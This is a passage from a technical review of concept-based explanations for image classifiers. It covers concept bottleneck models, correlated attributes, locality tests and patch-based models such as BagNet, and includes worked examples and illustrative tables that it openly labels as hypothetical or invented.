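Bader and colleagues write that every CBM detected the new attribute less accurately than random chance, which they set at 50%. That baseline fits only a model that outputs "yes" for half of the attributes. A model that outputs "yes" for only a tenth of them would find the new one 10% of the time by chance, so 45.7% could be a good result. The sum of the two scores is a fairer guide, and the CEM's 132.9 is well above the 100 expected by chance. The sum is still approximate, because the second score covers only pictures where the species had a recorded attribute of the same kind to lose, and because a model may output "yes" more often for some attributes than for others.

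A more serious objection is that generated pictures differ from photographs. A CBM trained on photographs might do worse on any generated bird, even an ordinary one. The results tables don't include generated birds with their normal attributes, which would show how much accuracy the model loses because the pictures are generated. The bird classifier's success on the trial pictures suggests that the species, at least, remain recognisable, but Bader and colleagues chose the species for that reason.

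Evidence from another dataset makes it unlikely that the generator is the whole explanation. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from five kinds of parts. They held out ten of the 50 classes, but every variant of every part still appeared in the training classes. The training and test pictures came from the same drawing program and differed only in how the parts were combined. A joint CBM identified 94–99% of the parts correctly on familiar classes. On the new combinations, it correctly identified 81% of wings, 77% of eyes, 72% of beaks and only 26% of tails.

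Ngo and colleagues also measured how much one part influences the model's reading of another. They took birds with an unusual combination of parts, such as a tail that doesn't normally go with their beak, and counted how often the model reported the usual tail instead. Then they hid the beak and counted again. Over all pairs of parts, hiding one part lowered the rate of such mistakes about the other by an average of 5.5 percentage points. This confirms that the model uses one part as evidence about another, but the effect is too small to explain all of the mistakes. The model may infer a tail from several other parts together, in which case hiding only one wouldn't prevent the mistake.

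The training labels contributed to the problem. FunnyBirds leaves out one or more parts in 41% of its training pictures, but the standard class-level labels still describe them, so the model has to guess those parts from the rest of the bird. Ngo and colleagues let the model name a class only if its predicted parts matched exactly one class in the table. On the new combinations, 93% of the classes it named were wrong. This fell to 60% when they trained it only on visible parts and ignored its answers for parts a separate detector couldn't find.

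After filtering, SUB contains only the pictures on which a vision-language model was most confident, so the new attributes are probably easier to see than in typical photographs. This makes the CBMs' failures more striking. But the species are also unusually easy to recognise, and a model may rely more on the species when it is obvious. The results may therefore overstate the problem for birds that look alike. The filter could also favour the vision-language models in the comparison if the pictures that were easy for the selecting model are also easy for them.

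Editing real photographs would avoid some of these problems. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes synCUB, a dataset made by changing attributes in CUB photographs of the same 33 species, with 2,933 image pairs left after checking. A researcher can use these pairs to compare a model's score for "yellow crown" before and after the edit, instead of counting how often the score passes a cutoff. If the edit changes only the crown, the scores for all other attributes should stay the same, so any change in the "yellow forehead" score would show directly that the model confuses the two.

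## Separating the contributions of attributes that occur together

In CelebA, nearly everyone with a beard or a necktie is a man. CAVs for the two attributes therefore point in similar directions, as Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025). If a classifier responds only to neckties, a small step along the beard CAV will still raise its score, and an analyst who tests one concept at a time will conclude that both matter.

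Similar CAVs don't necessarily mean that the network mixes the attributes up. Suppose it represents beards and neckties by two perpendicular directions of equal length, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the attributes are equally common in the probe images, with a correlation of $r$. Subtracting the average activations without a beard from those with one gives $d_1+r\,d_2$, because the bearded group also contains more neckties. The same calculation for neckties gives $d_2+r\,d_1$. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is

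$$\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

which is 0.8 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.99 for a correlation of 0.9. The probe images alone can make two well-separated concepts look almost identical.

### A worked example with a correlation of 0.9

A hypothetical classifier gives each face a score for "news presenter". A necktie raises the score by 2 points and a beard has no effect. Everything else in the photograph shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 2. The analyst doesn't know any of this and has 200 labelled photographs:

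| | Beard | No beard |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 95 | 5 |
| No necktie | 5 | 95 |

The correlation between the two attributes is 0.9. The analyst first fits a separate regression for each attribute, then one regression with both. The table shows the average results over many samples, with 95% margins of error.

| | Necktie | Beard |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | 0 |
| Estimated separately | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
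| Estimated jointly | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

Taken separately, the beard seems almost as important as the necktie, because its estimate includes 0.9 times the necktie's effect. The joint regression removes this error on average, but its margins are more than twice as wide. In general, a correlation of $r$ multiplies the standard error of each joint estimate by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated attributes. For 0.9, the factor is 2.3.

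If one of the two joint estimates comes out too high, the other usually comes out too low, so their sum is much more precise (2.0 ± 0.6) than their difference (2.0 ± 2.5). The analyst can be confident that neckties and beards together raise the score, but can't tell which of them matters more. All the evidence about the difference comes from the ten photographs that show only one of the attributes.

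### Making the concept vectors perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues train all the CAVs together and penalise any overlap between them. They put the $n$ vectors, each of length 1, into the rows of a matrix $C$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I_n\rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how poorly the vectors fit the concept labels. The entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosine similarities between the vectors, and $I_n$ is the identity matrix, so the second term adds up the squared similarities of all pairs. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.8 add 1.28 to it, since each pair appears twice. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty, and the analyst can give chosen pairs extra weight.

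They tested this on two networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with CAVs for all 40 attributes. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perpendicular and on average still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Very large values of $\alpha$ made the vectors perpendicular but much worse at recognising their concepts.

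They also used the computer-drawn FunnyBirds and paired each type of beak with a particular tail in 70% of the pictures. The method again produced almost perpendicular vectors with little loss of accuracy.

A more demanding test is whether changing one concept leaves the others unchanged. Erogullari and colleagues added the necktie CAV to the activations of a network that can redraw a face from edited activations. The ordinary vector added moustaches and eyeglasses along with the necktie, while the perpendicular one added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The evidence is example pictures rather than a count.

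In another test, they wrote a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. They also put a white box on half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the classifier's activations. Subtracting the ordinary CAV improved accuracy slightly on test images that all had a timestamp, but lowered it considerably on clean images. When they subtracted the perpendicular CAV instead, the classifier did well on both.

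These results support using perpendicular vectors to remove or add a concept. They are weaker evidence about how the network represents concepts, because the penalty would push the vectors apart regardless of that representation. "Goatee" and "moustache" both describe facial hair, so a network could plausibly represent them with overlapping directions. Accuracy fell for "young", possibly because the penalty removed part of that concept.

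### Dividing up the variance

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains when the analysis includes all the other concepts. They also include the true class, or *outcome*, so that a concept doesn't look important merely because it correlates with the class.

The method has two steps. First, a technique called partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts what these sums account for and repeats the search on the remainder. Second, for each pair of sums, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept is credited with the variance it explains beyond the concepts ranked above it. The credits and the unexplained share, $\sigma^2$, add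 up to 1:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

The order matters because the data don't determine who should get the shared part. In the news presenter example, the two attributes together explain 20% of the variance in the score. There are several ways to divide it:

| Method | Necktie | Beard |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute on its own | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| Only what the other attribute can't explain | 3.8% | 0% |
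| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| Strongest attribute first, as in ICON | 20.0% | 0% |

ICON's scores therefore do not measure only unique contributions, which are in the second row. Rane and colleagues describe their rule as a convention that suits screening because it keeps the number of wrongly flagged concepts low. The rule gives the right answer here, but only if the necktie ranks first. In samples of 200 photographs, the beard would rank first by chance about 6% of the time and would then receive most of the credit.

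Rane and colleagues ran a simulation in which they generated pictures from 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the image. They compared each method's scores with the true importance of the concepts, using an error measure that runs from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong). In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven alternatives had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew eight- to twelvefold, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth.

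The simulation somewhat favours ICON's convention. The 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so a correlated concept was nearly always irrelevant. If two correlated attributes both influence a classifier, ICON can give one of them credit that belongs to the other, and this test provides little evidence of how often that happens.

Rane and colleagues also trained ten skin cancer classifiers after adding a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs. ICON's score for the lens in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts and classes. They then probed the classifier trained without the lens, using images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma was as high as 0.94. The lens scored less than 1% with ICON and up to 12% with a linear probe.

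The method also found a shortcut nobody had planted. A network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, which correlated with binge drinking at only 0.23 in the sample. A network trained on a sample without this correlation was right 53.3% of the time. This drop is stronger evidence of the shortcut than ICON's attribution, because it doesn't depend on how one divides the shared variance.

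For a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age itself and less than 1% to other concepts such as the date of the scan. About 22% remained unexplained, either because the list lacked a relevant concept or because the network combined the listed ones nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish between these two causes.

### Restricting each unit to its own concept

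The methods so far analyse a finished network. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change how a CBM learns. Ordinary training requires the unit for "beard" to predict the beard label, but doesn't stop it from carrying other information, which is one way leakage arises. Their *minimal CBM* adds the reverse requirement that the label must predict the unit's value. For yes/no concepts, this amounts to a penalty proportional to

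$$\gamma\sum_j\big(z_j-t_j\big)^2,\qquad t_j=\begin{cases}+3&\text{if concept } j \text{ is present}\\-3&\text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. If every image with a beard gives exactly +3 and every other image −3, the value can't contain anything beyond the beard label. Interventions also become simpler, because a user who corrects the concept sets the unit to +3 or −3 instead of looking up a percentile.

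To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from training. They then estimated how much the units reduced uncertainty about these attributes, beyond the reduction from the training concepts' labels alone.

| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary CBM | Extra information, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
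| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects, the penalty removed all the extra information, and task accuracy fell sharply because the training concepts weren't enough to determine the class. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop isn't a fault, which seems right if the purpose is explanation. The ordinary CBM had reached 100% accuracy by using information beyond its named concepts. On photographs, the penalty removed much less, and the difference on CUB is about as large as the variation between runs.

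The penalty does little to separate a beard from a necktie. If the beard unit responds only to neckties, it still matches its target on every photograph that shows both attributes or neither. In the example above, it would incur a penalty on only ten of the 200 photographs. A minimal CBM limits the information a unit's value can carry, but the unit may still get that value from the wrong part of the picture.

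### Correlation is also knowledge

A bird with grey wings is likely to have a grey tail. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, therefore want related concepts to have similar vectors, which help to guess a missing value. Erogullari and colleagues instead aim for perpendicular vectors, which help to change a single concept.

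Raman and colleagues first checked whether existing methods capture relations between attributes. In a set of handwritten digits where each digit always had its own colour, each digit's CAV was always most similar to the CAV for its colour. Concept embedding models (CEMs) found the right match for only 87% of the concepts. On CUB, retraining with a different random seed often changed which concepts were most similar, for both CAVs and CEMs. An analyst should therefore be careful about inferring a relation between attributes from a single set of vectors.

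They got more reliable similarities directly from the labels, by treating two concepts as close if they tend to be present in the same training images. They used these to extend a user's corrections. For a concept $j$ that the user hasn't corrected, the method takes the average of the $q$ most similar corrected ones, $I(j)$:

$$\hat c_j=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j'\in I(j)}c_{j'}$$

For instance, if the user has confirmed the colour of the wings, body and head, the method might infer the tail's colour from the wings and body. This improved accuracy on CUB when the user had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Poorer similarities, taken from CAVs or CEMs, lowered accuracy by up to 10% compared with using none.

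A less drastic approach still uses the model's own predictions. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that takes all the concept values after a correction and updates them, leaving the user's values unchanged. The network learns from simulated corrections on labelled images and can be added to an already trained CBM. Without it, a CBM needed 13 corrections per image to get from about 68% to 90% accuracy on CUB. In some of the paper's tests, the network reduced the number of corrections needed for a given accuracy by over 70%.

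Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the relations into the CBM itself. The model predicts an average score $\mu$ for each concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the scores vary together. When a user corrects the concepts in a set $S$ to the values $\eta'_S$, the averages of the remaining concepts become

$$\bar\mu=\mu_{\setminus S}+\Sigma_{\setminus S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S-\mu_S)$$

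Their example is a Yellow Warbler whose main colour the model has failed to recognise as yellow. Suppose the model's raw scores are −0.5 for "yellow primary colour" and −0.4 for "yellow crown", each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The user corrects the first score to 2. The crown's score then rises by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, to 1.6, which raises its probability from about 40% to 83%.

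Setting a confirmed concept's score to a fixed percentile, as Koh and colleagues did, can lower a score that was already higher and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose a value that always moves the score towards the user's answer but stays within a plausible range. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the covariance matrix to an existing CBM, which avoids training a new one.

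### When an inferred value misleads

Letting a correction to one attribute change the others makes sense when the user mainly wants the right class with little effort and the images resemble the training data. CUB is an especially easy case because Vandenhirtz and colleagues use class-level labels, so each correction narrows down the species, which determines the other labels. The gains may be smaller with labels that describe individual photographs.

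The same feature can make explanations misleading. A male American Goldfinch in summer is bright yellow with a black cap. If a user confirms that its main colour is yellow, the model in the example above would raise "yellow crown" to 83% without any new evidence from the picture. A reader who sees "yellow crown: 83%" will probably assume the model detected a yellow crown.

Inferring one attribute from a related one fails on images that show only one of the two, and people often most want explanations for these unusual images. If a radiologist corrects one finding because a patient is atypical, the correction may cause the model to infer other findings that usually occur with it.

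The problem is harder to notice when corrections also affect unnamed variables in the model. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting a concept updates both correlated concepts and *residual* variables, which carry information that the named concepts leave out. The predicted class can then change for reasons that no concept in the explanation describes.

A simple safeguard is to mark each value as predicted from the image, entered by the user or inferred from a correction, and to keep the original prediction visible. After corrections have spread to other attributes, it would also be worth repeating the separate test on images that have only one of two related attributes.

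### Attributes that never occur apart

If the ten photographs with only one attribute were missing from the news presenter example, the correlation between the two attributes would be 1. The data would then determine only the sum of the two effects, however many more photographs with both attributes or neither were added. A necktie effect of 2 and a beard effect of 0 would fit exactly as well as 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 100 and −98.

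When two concepts have identical labels, the methods in this section can still produce an answer, but the answer comes from their assumptions. The two concepts have the same ordinary CAV, $w$. The penalty on overlap would replace it with two perpendicular vectors, each 45 degrees from $w$, but the labels don't determine the directions in which they turn. Both vectors could still classify images accurately for their concept, so neither the angle between them nor their accuracy would reveal the problem. In ICON, the two concepts would tie, and one of them would have to get all the shared credit. In a minimal CBM, both units would have the same target on every image.

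Only images that show one attribute without the other can separate the effects of the two. An analyst can test a finished classifier on new images of this kind, even if its training images never separated the attributes. Suppose the analyst adds 45 photographs with only a necktie and 45 with only a beard to the original 200. The estimated difference between the necktie's effect and the beard's goes from 2.0 ± 2.5 to 2.0 ± 0.8, which is enough to show that the necktie matters more. Reaching the same precision with photographs collected at random would take about 1,800 more. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can learn to tell the attributes apart only if its training data includes images that show one without the other.

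Images with one attribute but not the other are sometimes very hard to find. Rane and colleagues wanted to test whether their brain-age network used employment status as a stand-in for age, but they couldn't assemble a group in which the two were unrelated, because their youngest participants included no retired people. An analyst who can't photograph, generate or edit images to get the missing combination can still report a single effect for the two attributes together. In the example, "necktie or beard, not separable in these images: +2.0 ± 0.6" is less detailed than two separate effects, but the data support it.

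## Whether local concepts can capture global attributes

An attribute is *local* if a small part of the image is enough to decide whether it holds, and *global* if the decision needs all or most of the image. For example, an annotator can point to a necktie or a beard in a photograph, but not to the part of a face that makes it oval. Explanations built from parts, such as "blue crown, black bill", suit local attributes, but it is less clear that they can explain global ones.

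In much of the literature, a "local explanation" explains one prediction, and a "global explanation" explains how a classifier treats a class in general. These meanings are independent of the spatial ones, which are the only ones that matter for whether parts can explain a whole. For example, "this passport photograph failed because it is blurry" explains one prediction with a global attribute, while "a police logo raises the score for police van" describes the model's general behavior with a local one.

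| Attribute | What an annotator has to look at | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | the area around the eyes | local |
| Wing colour | the wing | local |
| Bill shorter than head | the bill and the head together | relational, within a small area |
| Blurry | the sharpness of edges throughout the picture | global, a matter of amount |
| Young | skin and hair, and the proportions of the face | global, partly amount and partly arrangement |
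| Oval face | the whole outline of the face | global, a matter of arrangement |
| Overall size of a bird | the bird and something of known size | relational, often undecidable from the picture |

A photograph rarely shows how big a bird is, because a small bird close to the camera can fill as much of the frame as a large one far away. Annotators and networks probably infer size from the species.

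### Whether models look at the named part

Even for a local attribute, the concept score may not depend on the part of the image that the attribute describes. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on the CUB birds, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of three ways of computing the map highlighted the leg. The maps for "bill shape" missed the bill, even on training pictures where the models predicted the concept correctly.

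*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results. A model could predict "bill shorter than head" without using the bill, and its maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill looked alike. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the model uses the right region, even though the same pixels also affect the other scores.

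These maps are rather weak evidence on their own. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few pictures and suspect existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also points out that the negative findings came from class-level labels, and that datasets with image-level labels need separate tests.

Margeloiu and colleagues ran one experiment with image-level labels, although it doesn't measure location. They trained CBMs to grade knee x-rays using a single concept. The concept's true value predicts the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept score must have carried other information from the x-ray. Independently trained CBMs had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from using the true value.

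### Changing the picture outside the region

A more direct check is to change the image and see which changes affect the score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines the *local region* $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ of concept $j$ in image $x$ as a smallest set of pixels that suffices to determine the concept. A concept predictor $g$ respects locality if nothing outside this region affects its score for the concept. The paper measures locality in three ways, each averaged over the $k$ concepts.

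*Locality leakage* looks for the worst possible change outside the region:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g(x')_j-g(x)_j\big|\qquad\text{where } x'=x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)$$

A value of 0 means that no such change can move the score, while a value of 1 means that some change can move it from a fully confident "no" to a fully confident "yes". Despite its name, this metric doesn't measure leakage in the usual sense of extra information in a concept score.

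*Locality intervention* uses only real images. It compares the score for image $x$ with the most different score among the images $X$ that have the same label for the concept:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\in X,\ c'_j=c_j}\ \big|g(x')_j-g(x)_j\big|$$

Here $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are the labels of the two images. The name is again confusing, because nobody corrects a concept value.

*Locality masking* covers part of the picture. Let $M(x,j)$ be the image with the region of concept $j$ covered, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of $j$. The relevant and irrelevant masking scores are

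$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g(M(x,j))_j-g(x)_j\big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j'\in S_j}\big|g(M(x,j'))_j-g(x)_j\big|$$

If a model relies on the right part of the image, covering the bill should change the bill's score, but covering the tail should not. The relevant score should therefore be high and the irrelevant score low.

Raman and colleagues first tested networks on generated pictures with one, two, four or eight shapes at fixed places, each a square or a triangle. The shape in one place gives no information about the shape in another, so using the rest of the picture doesn't help a model identify it. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Depth still affected leakage when the researchers held constant either the number of weights or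 the size of the picture area that affects each final unit. In networks without convolutions, extra layers did not consistently raise leakage.

Changing the training didn't solve the problem. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights reduced the leakage but also lowered accuracy. Training on deliberately altered images left the leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

High locality leakage is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool neural networks, and this metric searches for such changes. When Raman and colleagues penalised large changes, they still found slightly altered pictures with a leakage near 1. This shows that a score is fragile, but not that it depends on the wrong part of an ordinary picture.

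The masking scores support this reading. Raman and colleagues used CUB and COCO as well as the generated shapes. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and the concepts were ten kinds of object. They also tried concept embedding models (CEMs) and two other variants of the CBM. ProbCBMs represent each concept by a probability distribution over lists of numbers, and label-free CBMs take their concepts from a language model instead of human annotators.

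| Pictures | Model | Change in score when the concept's own region is covered | Change when another concept's region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated shapes | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Generated shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Generated shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
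| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the generated shapes, the ordinary CBM did about as well as a model can. Each place has two concepts, "square" and "triangle". When a mask hides a square, the score for "square" should fall from 1 to 0 and the score for "triangle" should stay at 0, so the average change should be 0.5. But the same model had a locality leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value.

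The CUB results are more worrying. Small average changes in score are expected, because most attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering a brown belly shouldn't change the "no" for "red belly". But covering the named part changed the score barely more than covering another part did. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the researchers covered the tail. The pattern was similar when they filled the masks with average values instead of black. The masks are rough, since CUB gives only one point for each body part, but this seems unlikely to explain why covering the named part and covering another part had almost the same effect.

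Locality intervention fell when the training data contained more of the available combinations of concepts. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for the eight shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO. However, the formula measures how consistent the scores are among images with the same label, and does not take the local region into account. A model that recognised every species and looked up its attributes would get a perfect 0 even if it used none of the named parts.

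Raman and colleagues also prove a result about how accurately a model can predict a concept from other concepts alone. Suppose $s$ known concept values each occur in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and each indicates the unknown concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. The total error is then at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With ten such values, $\beta=0.2$, and $\alpha=0.02$, this is 13%. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, so the real error can be larger for birds, whose attributes are strongly related.

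They advise collecting data with many combinations of concepts, and using smaller networks and richer concept representations such as those of CEMs and ProbCBMs. Varied combinations seem the best of these remedies, because they make other parts of the image less reliable for predicting a concept. The case for CEMs and ProbCBMs is weak. Both had lower locality leakage than the ordinary CBM on the generated shapes (0.724 and 0.635), but covering the wrong shape affected their scores almost as much as covering the right one.

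These locality metrics cannot test predictors of global attributes, which Raman and colleagues set aside. The local region of a global attribute is the whole image, so there are no outside pixels to change and locality leakage is always zero. Irrelevant masking is undefined because no other concept has a separate region. Relevant masking blanks the whole image, which would change almost any score. A model that predicted "young" from the absence of a necktie would therefore pass these tests.

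### Amount and arrangement

An explanation in terms of parts might score a global attribute by adding up evidence from the patches $x_p$ of an image:

$$s(x)=\sum_p e(x_p)$$

The function $e$ gives a patch the same evidence wherever it appears. Summing this evidence over all patches can capture attributes that depend on whether something is present or how much of it there is. For example, wrinkles count against "young" wherever they are, and an image with sharp edges in very few patches is probably blurry.

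A sum of patch scores cannot, however, capture how the patches are arranged. Suppose a picture of a bird consists of two dark patches and two pale ones. The bird has a dark back and a pale belly if the dark patches are on top, and the reverse if the pale ones are. The score is $2e(\text{dark})+2e(\text{pale})$ in both cases, whatever $e$ is. Further calculation on the sum doesn't help, since it starts from the same number for both birds. Taking the highest patch score instead of the sum has the same limitation.

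The argument holds exactly only if the patches carry no information about their position. Overlaps between patches limit how they can be arranged, and a patch that contains both the back and the belly shows their order directly.

The names people give to attributes often include a position too. "Dark back" and "pale belly" describe the arrangement that the four patches lose, so a list of part attributes can express more than a set of patches. For "oval face", the list would need entries such as "jaw narrower than cheekbones" or "face longer than it is wide". These are easier to define than "oval", but each still requires comparing distant parts of the face.

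In an ordinary network, a unit at one position in a deep layer's activation grid usually receives information from much of the image, so averaging over positions at the end is not enough for the argument to apply. A unit at the chin, for example, can respond to the outline of the whole face. A concept activation vector (CAV) for "oval face" may then work well, but the evidence it uses is not local.

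### How far patches go in practice

Testing how well a network can classify images from small patches requires restricting it to those patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet for this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet computes evidence for every class from each small patch and averages that evidence over the image, ignoring where the patches are. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

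BagNet had the right class among its top five for 87.6% of the photographs when it used patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, and for 80.5% when it used patches of 17 × 17 pixels. Recognising objects evidently depends much less on how their parts are arranged than one might think. BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. Five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

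Ordinary networks may work similarly to BagNet. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but not their positions. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network that sees the whole image, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. When they covered several distant patches at once, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of covering each patch separately. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so newer models may not resemble BagNet as closely.

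*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result with larger image pieces. Its method, ACE, needs no concept labels. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, groups segments that produce similar activations, and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. Using only the five most important groups, a network reached about 80% of its original accuracy.

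"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" reports a test in which segments from ACE's four most important groups were pasted at random places on a blank picture. The network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. A pattern of zebra skin was enough for the network to predict "zebra". But the coarsest segments can include much of an object, and pasting them preserves the arrangement inside each segment. The lower results for other classes could mean that arrangement matters there, or that ACE missed some of the evidence.

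ACE seems a poor tool for an attribute like "oval face". It stretches every segment to a standard size without keeping its proportions, which can make an oval outline look much like a round one. *FACE* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also criticises the segments for fragmenting objects and creating artificial edges. In its insertion and deletion tests, ACE's concepts were less faithful to the network's behaviour than those of three other methods.

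*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) compares patches with whole images more directly. It uses the vision-language model CLIP to score how well descriptions fit the whole image and each of 16 patches. The concepts are class names for the whole image and attributes for the patches. In the version that links the two levels, the concepts active for the whole image determine which attributes can be used for the patches.

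| Task accuracy | CLIP features, whole image | CLIP features, patches only | Attributes, patches only | Attributes, patches linked to whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 81.9% | 47.8% | 59.6% | 73.2% |
| SUN (717 kinds of scene) | 65.8% | 46.0% | 42.3% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet | 79.4% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 78.5% |

Patches alone did much worse than whole images, but losing the arrangement of parts is only one possible reason. CLIP learned from whole images and may perform poorly on isolated patches. The attribute models also use only the patch with the most evidence for each class, so they never combine a red belly in one patch with a black wing in another.

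The gain from linking the levels doesn't show that patches can capture a global attribute. The whole-image concepts are class names, so the link gives the patch level information about which classes are likely. On CUB, the linked patch level's accuracy stayed between 72.0% and 73.7% whether the image had 4 patches or 256. Much of that accuracy must come from the whole image, because a 256th of a photograph contains very little of a bird.

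Linking did improve the choice of attributes. Panousis and colleagues divided the number of attributes that both the model and the annotators marked as present by the number that either marked. For single CUB photographs, this overlap was 10.4% with patches only and 17.6% with the link. Even with the link, the model and the annotators mostly marked different attributes.

### A test for one attribute

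An analyst can measure how much of a global attribute the local concepts capture by comparing three trained predictors of that attribute. The first uses only the scores of the named local concepts. The second is a BagNet, which can use anything in the patches, named or not. The third takes the whole image as input. All three need the same training and test images, with the attribute present in half of them.

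The results also need a ceiling, because no predictor can reliably match labels on which people disagree. Suppose two annotators agree on a share $a$ of the images. If each gives the right answer with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent, then $a=q^2+(1-q)^2$, and

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A perfect predictor would match one annotator's labels with probability $q$. If the annotators agree on 82% of the images, this ceiling is 90%.

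All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Attribute | Annotators agree | Ceiling | Whole image | All patches | Named local concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 90.5% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 91% |
| Young | 82% | 90% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Oval face | 68% | 80% | 77% | 62% | 60% |
| Attractive | 58% | 70% | 79% | 78% | 66% |

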